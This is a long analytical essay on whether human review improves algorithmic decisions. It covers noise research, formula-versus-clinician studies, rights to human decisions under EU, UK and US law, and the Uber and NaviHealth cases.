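Noise has several sources. One judge may be stricter than another with everyone, which the book calls level noise. A judge may be unusually harsh on a particular type of case, which is pattern noise, or may decide the same case differently on another day, which is occasion noise. Advisor Perspectives' *Understanding Our Dismal Ability to Forecast* (2021) gives total error as bias squared plus the square of each type of noise. A fixed rule sets all the noise terms to zero. As Sibony said in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, eliminating noise means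 removing "the human element of the judgment".

Hai-Jew (2023), in *Book review*, quotes the book's acknowledgement that a model of you removes your subtlety along with your pattern noise. The argument against review assumes that most of what feels like subtlety is noise. Kahneman and his co-authors base that assumption on the studies, but they describe models as only "consistently better than people, but not much better", because much of human behaviour cannot be predicted by any method.

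### Formulas against people working alone

Later reviews have mostly confirmed Meehl's finding. Grove and colleagues (2000) reviewed 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate than clinicians on average and much more accurate in about a third of the comparisons, according to Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) found an advantage of 13 percent across 67 studies, and of 17 percent for violent or criminal behaviour.

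The most recent evidence, on offending, comes from *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025), a preregistered review of 31 studies that compared the two directly. Across 169 results from 45,673 judgements of risk, total scores on the tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unstructured judgements did. The advantage held across different populations and settings, and it remained when weaknesses in the studies were taken into account. This strongly supports the claim that a person working without a tool predicts reoffending worse than the tool does.

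The evidence from medicine is less one-sided. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that diagnostic rules were rarely better than doctors. No rule both missed a smaller share of the sick and cleared more people of having the disease than doctors did. A plausible reason is that doctors examine a condition that is already present, whereas parole boards have to guess at future conduct.

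### Does review therefore add nothing?

These studies compare a person alone with a formula alone. A reviewer starts from the formula's answer, so someone who predicts worse than the formula may still improve on that answer.

Suppose a formula estimates the cost of insurance claims with a typical error of 10, and an employee does so with a typical error of 15. If neither is biased and their errors are unrelated, the plain average of the two estimates has a typical error of about 9. This is better than the formula alone, even though the employee is much less accurate, because the two sometimes miss in opposite directions and their errors partly cancel.

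The gain from combining the employee's estimate with the formula's depends on how much their errors overlap. If the correlation between their errors is above 0.25, the plain average is worse than the formula alone. Giving the employee's estimate a smaller weight can still help, but only up to a correlation of two-thirds. In practice the overlap may be large, because the two share many of the same facts and neither can foresee bad luck. The overlap has to be measured, because comparing the accuracy of the two doesn't reveal it.

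Reviewers with the power to override, though, usually replace the formula's answer in the cases they pick instead of averaging it with their own. If the formula is off by 10, too high as often as too low, and the reviewer moves its answer by 10, a change in the right direction removes the error and a change in the wrong direction doubles it. Since a doubled error counts four times as much, the reviewer has to choose the right direction more than three times in four to improve on the formula. For changes of 5, the reviewer has to be right more than five times in eight. So being right more often than not isn't enough, and small changes that go the right way only 55 percent of the time, like some that British manufacturers made to their sales forecasts, will generally do harm.

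However, a reviewer adds noise only where they intervene. A judge who decides every case from scratch can be inconsistent in all of them, while a reviewer who changes one output in fifty leaves the other 49 as consistent as before. A reviewer who intervened only when they knew a decisive fact the formula lacked, such as a broken leg that rules out a predicted trip, would improve almost any formula. The argument against review therefore rests on the empirical claim that people depart from good rules too often. There is evidence for this, since officials who override risk scores have mostly not improved the predictions.

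Dawes's claim is narrower than the conclusion others draw from it. He wrote that nobody had shown people to be better than formulas "when both are based on the same codable input variables", which leaves out private information. Private information may also explain the few studies in Grove's review in which experts clearly did better, since in almost all of those the experts had more data than the formula.

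### Structured judgement

A more direct reply is that the studies are evidence against unstructured judgement, and people can judge in a more disciplined way. Since the 1990s many forensic psychologists have used structured professional judgement. The evaluator works through a list of risk factors supported by research, rates whether each is present and how much it matters in this case, and then decides on an overall rating of low, moderate or high without using a formula.

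Palo Alto University reports that a survey of 113 studies by Guy (2008) found this method about as accurate as formulas, particularly when researchers used the evaluator's final rating instead of adding up the items. Singh, Grann and Fazel (2011) reached a similar result from 68 studies with 25,980 participants. So the evaluator's final rating, which critics expect to add noise, did not seem to make the predictions worse.

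That last point is in some doubt. *Assessing Youth Who Sexually Offended* notes that researchers often test these checklists by adding up the items mechanically, which turns them into formulas, and that few comparisons test the evaluator's own rating. Studies by a tool's designers also report about twice the predictive accuracy that independent studies do. Even if evaluators match a formula, an agency that already has a good score would need another reason to pay for them, though a list of things to treat or supervise may be reason enough.

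Kahneman would accept much of this reply. In the McKinsey Quarterly interview, he recommends splitting a problem into parts and judging each on the facts before forming an overall view, which is close to what a structured checklist requires. The dispute is then about how to organise the reviewer's work, and it no longer supports the claim that judgement itself is too arbitrary to use.

### What the formula predicts

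All these comparisons score people and formulas against a recorded outcome, which may be a poor measure of what matters. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but researchers usually have data only on arrests or convictions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that many crimes go unreported and that recorded crime depends partly on police resources.

Suppose people in two districts offend at the same rate, but police patrol one district twice as heavily and make twice as many arrests there. A formula trained on arrests will give that district's residents higher scores, and a test against later arrests will confirm the scores. A judge who knows about the patrols and discounts the scores will appear to be making errors. The test cannot detect the formula's bias because the later arrests have the same bias. Sunstein (2022) accepts in *Governing by Algorithm* that discrimination may affect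 the outcome an algorithm predicts, but argues that well-built algorithms still hold great promise for reducing discrimination.

The objection shows that formulas may win some comparisons unfairly, but not that reviewers would do better. A judge may have no more information about unrecorded crime than the formula does, and may share the prejudices of the police. Dawes was impatient with the general complaint that measuring a different outcome would favour human judgement, because critics had made it for 25 years without producing an example.

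A different problem arises when a judgement has no correct answer. John Kay's *Book review* (2021) describes the world of *Noise* as one of "bullseyes waiting to be hit". A prison sentence is hard to fit into that picture, because a judge deciding what someone deserves is not estimating a quantity that later events will reveal. Prospect's *Signal failure* points out that, according to *Noise* itself, the book's error equation does not apply to such evaluative judgements. The equation also treats errors in both directions as equally serious, which they often aren't. Underestimating how much weight a lift can carry wastes money, but overestimating it may kill someone.

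If there is no correct sentence for a crime, one can't say that a judge who departs from a guideline makes decisions less accurate. But one can still object that two people who did the same thing got different punishments depending on who heard the case. Prospect accepts that this is unfair and argues that "inconsistent" is a better word for it than "noise". For decisions with no correct answer, the complaint against human judgement is about unequal treatment, and a defence of human review has to address that.

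## The case for review as a right to be heard, and what the law requires

Some people defend human review even if it doesn't make decisions more accurate on average, often citing cases like Catherine Taylor's. When Taylor applied for federal housing assistance in Arkansas, the agency refused her because she failed an automated background check that collected data from the web. The check had flagged her by mistake, and nobody noticed until one conscientious person looked into the result. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) retells the story from a book by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil.

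A low average error rate is little comfort to someone in Taylor's position. She wants to point out the mistake, learn why the agency refused her, ask for an exception if the rule fits her badly, and know who is accountable for the refusal.

The case for letting people add facts is partly about accuracy, but it differs from the claim that reviewers notice things a system misses. A judge who reads remorse in a defendant's face relies on an impression that nobody else can check. An applicant who shows that a criminal record carries another person's date of birth supplies evidence that the reviewer only has to read.

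Reasons help the person decide whether to object and what to object to. Writing them also makes the official find grounds that will stand up, but this benefit shrinks if the official signs reasons that a system has drafted. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to have AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and evidence. A human referee would review and sign each ruling, and the state hoped to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. The claimant would still receive reasons, but a referee could hardly check them against a transcript in five minutes.

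Exceptions matter because a system can apply a rule correctly and still treat someone badly. Suppose a rule stops a benefit after two missed appointments, and a claimant missed both while in intensive care. Only someone with the authority to make an exception can help. That person can also be required to explain the decision and correct it, which is what most people mean by accountability.

Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, add that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. They argue that the flaws in human judgement described in the previous section are not enough to justify handing such decisions to machines. Shany (2023) examines how advocates have justified new human rights and applies the same criteria to a right to a human decision. The criteria are a moral claim, analysis of a problem and broad political support. Political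 support is easy to find, since legislatures on several continents have passed versions of the right. The moral claim and the analysis of the problem are more open to challenge.

### Huq's objections

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, concludes that none of these interests can justify a legal right to a human decision when the state uses machine learning to hand out benefits or penalties.

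The argument from dignity depends on the assumption that human decision-makers show more respect than machines do. Huq doubts this, especially in welfare offices and criminal courts that process people in bulk. An official there may rank someone in a few minutes, may take a dislike to them, and will hear about their failings in front of others, so an impersonal system might be less humiliating. But people in studies that Green cites found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. Huq would reply that such feelings can change as people get used to machines, and The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* likewise suggests that public preferences for human decisions may fade over time.

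Following those preferences can also make decisions worse. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at locating defective water pipes, because residents wanted people to choose where to dig. The people who took over found far fewer defective pipes.

Huq is also unpersuaded by the demand for reasons. Officials often act without giving any, as when police stop someone in the street or the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case, and other people's minds are as opaque as a complex model. Designers also have reasons for choosing a system's data and aims, although they make those choices long before any particular case. This reply works better against the demand to understand a model than against the demand to understand a refusal. Taylor needed to know that the background check had found a criminal record, so that she could say it wasn't hers,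 but she didn't need to know how the check worked.

Huq's most serious objection is to the argument from new facts. He thinks adding a human decision may produce more errors than it removes, and that the benefit to someone like Catherine Taylor distracts from everyone else. His example is federal sentencing, where differences between judges grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled, after the Supreme Court made the sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005.

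Huq argues that limiting review to people the system has refused would not solve the problem, because the people who appeal are not reliably the ones with a good case. They may just have more money or know-how. He imagines "Elizabeth Taylors", whom the system refused correctly but who appeal with false or irrelevant facts. The reviewer cannot easily tell them from the Catherines. Each Elizabeth who succeeds also harms someone else, such as a needier applicant who loses the place.

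He also argues that new facts are often legally irrelevant. If a statute lists the facts that determine eligibility, nothing else an applicant says can count. That is true of requests for an exception, but it doesn't answer Taylor's complaint. The accuracy of the facts matters more when a rule depends strictly on a few of them. An applicant who cannot argue that an income limit is unfair can still show that the income on file belongs to someone else.

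Huq prefers repairing the whole system to correcting individual decisions. He proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which would cover due process, privacy and equality, and he supports audits. But an agency has to learn about errors before it can repair them, and individual complaints are one way it does. Huq accepts that they may help diagnose wider faults. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to regulation of whole systems. Having both seems more sensible than choosing one.

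Huq and the defenders of a hearing also disagree less than they appear to. Huq would not use machines for decisions that involve moral judgements, or where nothing measurable corresponds to what the decision-maker cares about. Those exceptions cover much of what defenders of a hearing want to protect. Huq's objections are strongest where the question is a prediction and the person affected has nothing to add except disagreement.

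### Sign-off and appeal

Huq's worry about reviewers who add errors applies mainly to officials who routinely check outputs. These reviewers usually see the same file as the system, hear nothing from the person affected, and have many more files waiting. In an appeal, somebody has complained and may bring a document or a witness. Evidence that routine overrides make predictions worse therefore doesn't show that appeals do, nor does a successful appeals system show that routine sign-off catches errors.

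Incentives can weaken sign-off further. Under the Nevada plan, a referee who agrees with the draft only has to sign it, while one who disagrees has to revise it, and the department then investigates the discrepancy. Even if the department only wants to improve the software, disagreeing gives the referee more work and more explaining to do.

The share of appealed decisions that reviewers overturn is hard to interpret, though people often cite it as evidence that an algorithm is bad. In an invented example, an agency's system refuses 1,000 applications, 100 of them wrongly. Fifty of the people wrongly refused appeal, along with 200 of those rightly refused. The table compares a careful reviewer with a lenient one.

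| | Careful reviewer | Lenient reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals overturned | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Right refusals overturned | 20 of 200 | 50 of 200 |
| Overturn rate | 24% | 36% |
| Errors remaining, from 100 | 80 | 110 |

The lenient reviewer overturns more decisions and leaves the agency with more errors than it started with. Neither reviewer's overturn rate is close to the system's true error rate on refusals, which is 10 percent. A high overturn rate may mean that the system is bad, that mainly people with the strongest cases appeal, that people bring evidence the system never had, or that the reviewer is generous.

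Neither reviewer helps the 50 people whom the agency wrongly refused and who never appealed. Many people don't know that they can object. In a 2026 survey by the Dutch data-protection authority, nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention when an automated system makes a decision about them, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

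### European law

That right comes from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Regulators treat this as a prohibition, so it applies whether or not a person invokes it.

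The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the automation, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

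Article 22 therefore covers both sign-off before a decision and appeal after it. The prohibition does not apply if a person takes a real part in making the decision, and that person need never hear from the individual concerned. If the organisation relies on the contract or consent exception instead, it must offer the individual a human reviewer afterwards. An organisation that wants to avoid both has an incentive to add a person who approves everything.

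Regulators have tried to close this gap by requiring human involvement to be meaningful. The Dutch authority proposed in 2025 that reviewers must have real authority to overrule the algorithm and must use it when warranted. National Law Review adds that the reviewer needs enough information to depart from a recommendation, and that routine approval is unlikely to be enough. These tests cover the reviewer's powers and conduct, but they don't require anyone to show that the reviewer improves decisions or that the affected person had a chance to speak.

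The Court of Justice of the European Union extended Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated her score, but it gave her only a general account, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision.

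The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led lenders to refuse a consumer loan. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the borrower would lack effective protection, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

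The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a person who simply follows the score, but it doesn't settle how much reliance is too much. A lender who follows the score 99 times in 100 presumably draws strongly on it. A rate of 80 in 100 is harder to judge, particularly if the score is accurate and a careful reviewer would agree with it that often anyway.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and policing, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output against the evidence. For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd,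 at least two people generally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

Organisations that use high-risk systems must also assign oversight to people with suitable competence, training and authority. These duties apply to the listed high-risk uses from 2 December 2027. Article 14 is more specific than the GDPR about what a reviewer needs, but sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. It is meant to keep the system under control and does not itself provide a hearing.

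The prohibition in Article 22 may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite the article as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are lawful. PPC Land reports that the new text would expressly allow an organisation to automate a decision even when a person could have made it.

### British and American law

The United Kingdom relaxed its rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 in British law and defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. Earlier guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office similarly said that a decision does not fall outside the rules just because a person has "rubber-stamped" it.

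Organisations in Britain can now automate significant decisions on the basis of their legitimate interests, as Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains. EU law still requires contract, legal authorisation or consent. Britain keeps stricter limits for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Organisations must also tell people about the decision and let them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. British law therefore relies more on appeal and less on involving a person from the start, which mainly protects people who know how to object.

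The United States has no general right to human review of algorithmic decisions. The Wisconsin Supreme Court came close to establishing one in *State v. Loomis* (2016), when it ruled that a risk score could inform a sentence but could not be the determining factor. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular. If judges may use a score only to support sentences they would have passed anyway, the score can't improve any of them.

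### Uber's automated deactivations

The largest penalty so far under Article 22 concerns Uber drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French data-protection authority, CNIL, traces the case to a 2020 complaint by a human rights association, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France. Because Uber's European headquarters is in Amsterdam, the Dutch data-protection authority led the investigation in cooperation with CNIL.

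In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000. It found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software had tracked driving behaviour and customer ratings and acted on them without any human assessment. The software temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking needless detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they did not intend to complete. It also suspended drivers with low ratings, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. The authority found as well that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automatic decisions.

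The driver lost all income from Uber for as long as the account was closed, so the authority considered the effect significant. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have looked at the decisions first. The fine is about 1.85 percent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and the legal maximum is 4 percent.

According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that drivers could dispute them, and that it never permanently deactivated those accounts without human review. It denies ever automating permanent deactivation, and calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed, and the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*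 confirmed in October 2026 that there was no final judicial decision yet.

Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) describes an April 2023 judgment in favour of Uber drivers. The court rejected Uber's defence that humans reviewed the algorithm's decisions, because it found that these reviews were only symbolic. It also held that trade secrecy did not entitle Uber to withhold information that would help explain the decisions.

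The missing human assessment was itself the breach, so the regulator did not have to decide whether a human reviewer would have been more accurate than the software. For suspected fraud, a hearing would probably have improved accuracy too, because a driver could explain that a detour was due to a closed road or a passenger's request. The case for a hearing about ratings is less obvious, since the average itself is not in dispute, but a driver might persuade a reviewer that passengers had marked them down for their accent or for delays that were not their fault.

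### Nursing-home denials in the United States

Uber allegedly left people out of its decisions, but the American insurers in the next case had people, including doctors, throughout the process. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that the government pays to cover older and disabled people. Several of them hired NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, to manage care after a hospital stay. NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of 6 million patients to predict how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing home.

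The idea had a reasonable basis. For decades, nursing homes had kept some patients longer than necessary because they were paid to, and many experts think such patients often do better at home. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, investigated how the predictions affected individual patients.

Frances Walter was 85, with a shattered shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. The algorithm predicted that she could leave her Wisconsin nursing home after 16.6 days, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. According to her medical notes, she was in extreme pain and could not dress, use the bathroom or push a walker without help. Two days before the denial, a medical director at NaviHealth had cited the 16.6-day estimate when concluding that she no longer qualified. A doctor had therefore reviewed the case, but had used the algorithm's prediction as evidence for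 the decision. More than a year later a federal judge called the insurer's conclusion "at best, speculative". By then Walter had spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes.

Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020, and her doctor told her to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks. An algorithm predicted a stay of 15 days. Her insurer, UnitedHealthcare, stopped paying a few days after the 15 days were up, when staff still had to move her in a harness. Human reviewers upheld that decision twice, when her daughter appealed to the insurer and then to an outside review body. Millam went home after nearly three months with a bill of almost $40,000, and a judge later ordered the insurer to pay all of it.

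The prediction may have been a sound average and still a bad reason to stop paying. If it is a typical length of stay for similar patients, a large share of them, perhaps about half, will need longer. Under Medicare's rules, coverage depends on whether this patient still needs skilled care, and a doctor's order to keep weight off the leg for six weeks is important evidence of that need.

STAT later reported why staff rarely departed from the prediction. In 2022 NaviHealth told case managers to keep nursing-home stays within 3 percent of the days the algorithm projected, and in 2023 it narrowed that to 1 percent. For a prediction of 16.6 days, 1 percent is about four hours. If NaviHealth applied the target to a manager's whole caseload, one patient could stay longer only if others left early.

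Case managers who missed the target faced discipline or dismissal, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, and one told STAT that NaviHealth had fired her partly for missing it. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024) recounts that when some employees argued that particular patients needed more time, the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm. In STAT's summary, included in the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, NaviHealth's staff complained that the technology was usurping their medical discretion.

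A high rate of agreement between staff and algorithm under such a target is not evidence that the algorithm is right, because the company had made agreement a measure of the reviewers' performance. The reviewers may have known a good deal about each patient, but they had little freedom to use that knowledge.

UnitedHealth denies that the nH Predict tool decides coverage. It says the tool is a guide to what help a patient may need, and that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms. Patients' families sued in Minnesota in November 2023. The Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that the surviving claims concern a promise in the insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The families are relying on a contract because no American law gives them a general right to a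 human decision.

On 9 March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the insurer to hand over a wide range of documents about its use of AI in claims, as ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* reports. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) then changed the schedule to give the plaintiffs until September 2026 to submit expert evidence on whether the case can proceed as a class action. In August the two sides were still disputing which defences the insurer could raise, and the court had not yet decided whether the algorithm had replaced the doctors.

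The plaintiffs allege that more than 90 percent of the denials that patients appeal are reversed, and they describe this as the algorithm's error rate. Ross and Herman also found from federal records that most denials of skilled nursing care are eventually overturned. Both figures cover only the people who appealed. The Hospitalist's account of the lawsuit puts that share at 0.2 percent of policyholders. If 2 in every 1,000 appeal and nearly all of them win, the other 998 denials could be mostly right or mostly wrong. An appeal may also succeed because of medical notes that nobody had sent to the insurer.

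The low number of appeals doesn't show that the other patients were content. Medicare Advantage appeals have five stages, and the patients are old, ill and often unaware that an algorithm was involved. Chris Comfort, who runs operations at a palliative care hospital in New York, told STAT that the process can take two and a half years for patients with three months to live. The right to appeal does little for patients who die before a judge hears their case.

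### Oversight that gives false security

Green would regard the nursing-home case as typical. Of the 41 policies he surveyed, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and only 7 call for meaningful human input. None of those 7 defines "meaningful" precisely. Green sees little reason in the evidence on how people use algorithms to expect any of the three approaches to work, partly because people tend to defer to automated advice even after training.

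Such rules can therefore do harm by making a questionable system seem safe to adopt. An agency that would hesitate to let a faulty algorithm decide alone may buy it once a person has to approve the result. If the agency doesn't trust the algorithm without frequent overrides, Green argues, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

Oversight rules also affect who takes the blame. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system matched him wrongly. The companies that supplied the technology blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and disciplined the staff involved. He had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The officers should have checked more carefully, but he and the suppliers had given them a very unreliable tool. Austria's public employment service has prepared a similar defence. It praises its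 algorithm for assessing jobseekers as objective and precise, but calls it only a second opinion when critics point out its limits.

This weakens the argument from answerability, since reviewers who cannot change the system, the workload or the targets are poorly placed to be held responsible for the outcome. NaviHealth's case managers were the closest to patients of anyone in the company but had the least say over the 1 percent target.

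Green proposes that institutions should have to justify their oversight before they rely on it. An agency that wants to use an algorithm in high-stakes decisions would first explain in writing why the algorithm suits the task and give evidence that the planned human review works. It would then publish this justification, and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed the justification and a democratic process had approved it. If the agency had no good evidence that people could oversee the algorithm, it could not use it in those decisions.

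The proposal puts the burden of proof in the right place, but blocking every imperfect combination of official and algorithm could make decisions less accurate. An agency that can't meet the standard would presumably go back to officials working alone, and there are good reasons, given in the previous section, to think that they often predict worse than a formula. Green's standard is also of little help in judging hearings, because most of the evidence he relies on concerns whether reviewers correct predictions.

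In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) is even more pessimistic about Article 22, concluding that the right has failed both to make decisions accurate and to protect dignity. He would replace a general right to a human in the loop with human involvement before the loop (designing the system), after it (contesting decisions) and above it (supervising the whole). In the nursing-home case, someone with authority over the system could have abolished the 1 percent target, which no individual appeal could do.

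An agency could adapt Green's test to appeals fairly easily. It could report how many people know they can object, how long they wait, and whether the reviewer may consider new evidence and change the result. It could also have independent reviewers re-examine a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed, with help from the people refused. The agency could then estimate how many people in Catherine Taylor's position never appealed, which it cannot do from an overturn rate.

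## How inconsistent human decisions are, and whether algorithms do better

If an agency asks independent reviewers to re-examine a sample of its refusals, the reviewers will probably disagree with one another. A noise audit measures how much professionals disagree by giving several of them the same case files, asking each to decide alone, and comparing their answers. The auditors don't need to know the right answer, because if two underwriters quote very different prices for the same policy, at least one of them is wrong.

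### Noise audits

*Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016), an article that preceded the book of the same name, describes audits at two financial firms. Managers wrote realistic case files, and about 70 professionals at one firm and 50 at the other each spent half a day putting a dollar value on two to four of them. Nobody told the participants that the study was about consistency.

For every pair of employees, the researchers divided the difference between the two figures by their average. Figures of $600 and $1,000, for example, differ by 50 percent of their $800 average. Executives had expected 5 to 10 percent, but the average was 48 percent at one firm and 60 percent at the other. Even the case with the least disagreement had 34 percent. People with five or more years in the job disagreed about as much as everyone else.

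The book also reports an audit of an insurance company. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, the median difference was 55 percent between underwriters pricing the same policy and 43 percent between adjusters valuing the same claim. Asked what difference they would expect, 828 executives in various industries gave a median answer of 10 percent. A 55 percent difference means that one underwriter might quote $10,000 and another $17,600. These mistakes don't cancel out, because the high quote drives the customer away and the low one loses the insurer money.

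People also give different answers when they judge the same case twice. Kahneman and colleagues note that when software developers estimated the time for the same task on two separate days, their estimates differed by 71 percent on average. When pathologists rated the same biopsies twice, the correlation between their first and second ratings was only 0.61.

Because everyone in an audit reads the same file, private information can't explain the spread. This makes audits better evidence of noise than comparisons of real decisions, though they are somewhat artificial. The two financial firms used ten cases in total, and an underwriter at work might ask a colleague before sending out an odd quote. Asking might reduce the spread, but it would have to reduce it a great deal to reach the 10 percent that executives expect.

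### Sentences and asylum claims

In similar exercises, judges each sentence the defendants in an identical set of files. In one of these, the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years, according to Next Big Idea Club's summary of the book *Noise*. That is roughly the level of disagreement among the financial staff. The judges may have taken less care than they would in court, though, because they weren't sending anyone to prison.

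In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) analysed about 140,000 rulings by 225 American immigration judges and 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers. They compared officials who worked in the same place and decided claims from the same country. In Miami's immigration court, a Colombian applicant had a 5 percent chance of winning asylum before one judge and an 88 percent chance before another. In one regional asylum office, some officers granted asylum to none of their Chinese applicants, while others granted it to as many as 68 percent.

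The comparison relies on clerks assigning cases at random, which should give judges with large caseloads about the same share of strong claims. Two judges with the same standards who each heard 100 claims would seldom differ by more than 15 percentage points through luck, so luck can't explain a gap of 83. But assignment may not have been fully random. Hangartner, Lauderdale and Spirig (2025), in *Inferring Individual Preferences from Group Decisions*, note that the officials in this and similar studies may have faced different cases. For example, a judge who heard mostly people without lawyers would grant fewer claims for that reason alone, since Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that the quality of representation strongly affected the result.

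Hangartner and colleagues studied a cleaner setting, the Swiss court that hears asylum appeals. In 2007 the court used software to assign each appeal to three judges, based only on the language of the case, its urgency, and the judges' mother tongues and workloads. The researchers compared 1,739 appeals, allowing for the appellant's country of origin. They confirmed that appellants with a lawyer or legal adviser, who won more often, were no more likely to get a lenient judge.

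The Swiss court publishes each panel's decision but not how each judge voted, so the researchers estimated each judge's leniency from the decisions of all the panels the judge sat on. Judges from the right-wing Swiss People's Party would have granted about 4.8 percent of comparable appeals if they had decided alone, and judges from the left-wing Social Democrats 20.3 percent. The strictest judge would have granted 4.6 percent and the most lenient 34.7 percent.

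How many appellants this affected depends on what the judges disagreed about. Suppose a strict judge would grant 5 of 100 appeals and a lenient one 20. If both rank the appeals by strength in the same order, the lenient judge would also grant the strict judge's 5, and they would disagree about 15 people. If their rankings are unrelated, they would on average agree on only one grant and disagree about 23 people. Hangartner and colleagues calculated that another panel would have changed the result in 8.4 percent of cases if judges differ only in how strong an appeal must be for them to grant it, and in 26.9 percent if their views of the merits are unrelated. The researchers think the truth is closer to the lower figure, since judges probably agree to some extent about which claims are strong.

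Comparing grant rates can therefore understate inconsistency. Two judges who each grant 10 appeals in 100 have the same grant rate, but if their views of the merits are unrelated, they would disagree on about 18 of every 100 cases. The gap between two judges' grant rates is the minimum share of cases on which they would disagree. If the two Miami judges did hear comparable claims, at least 83 in every 100 Colombians would have lost before one and won before the other.

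The Swiss panels also involve people reviewing another person's draft. The presiding judge sees the case first and drafts the decision, and the other two judges can vote it down. In about 45 percent of cases, the presiding judge's view seems to have settled the matter even against the majority's preference, probably because the others would have had to study the file closely to object. Even so, the panels' inconsistency rate was 8.4 percent, compared with the 10.3 percent it would have been if the presiding judge had always decided alone.

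### Rulings before a meal break

The best-known evidence that irrelevant things sway judges is *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), a study of 1,112 rulings, mostly on requests for release, by eight experienced judges on two Israeli parole boards. Two food breaks split each day into three sessions. The judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65 percent of the time at the start of a session and almost never by the end, and the rate returned to about 65 percent after the break. The researchers suggested that repeated decisions tire judges, who then fall back on the easier option, leaving the prisoner where he is.

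This conclusion holds only if the order of cases is unrelated to their merits. Danziger and colleagues argued that it was unrelated, because the order depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, and the judge decided when to break without knowing what was coming next. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, interviewed lawyers, a parole judge and prison and court staff, who said the order was not random. Boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. Those prisoners won 15 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for those with a lawyer.

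Hearing prisoners without lawyers last would explain only part of the pattern, since it would lower the success rate from 35 to 15 percent, while the observed rate fell from 65 percent to almost nothing. Danziger and colleagues replied that the effect persisted when they controlled for legal representation, but Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, points out that they didn't report whether it had become smaller.

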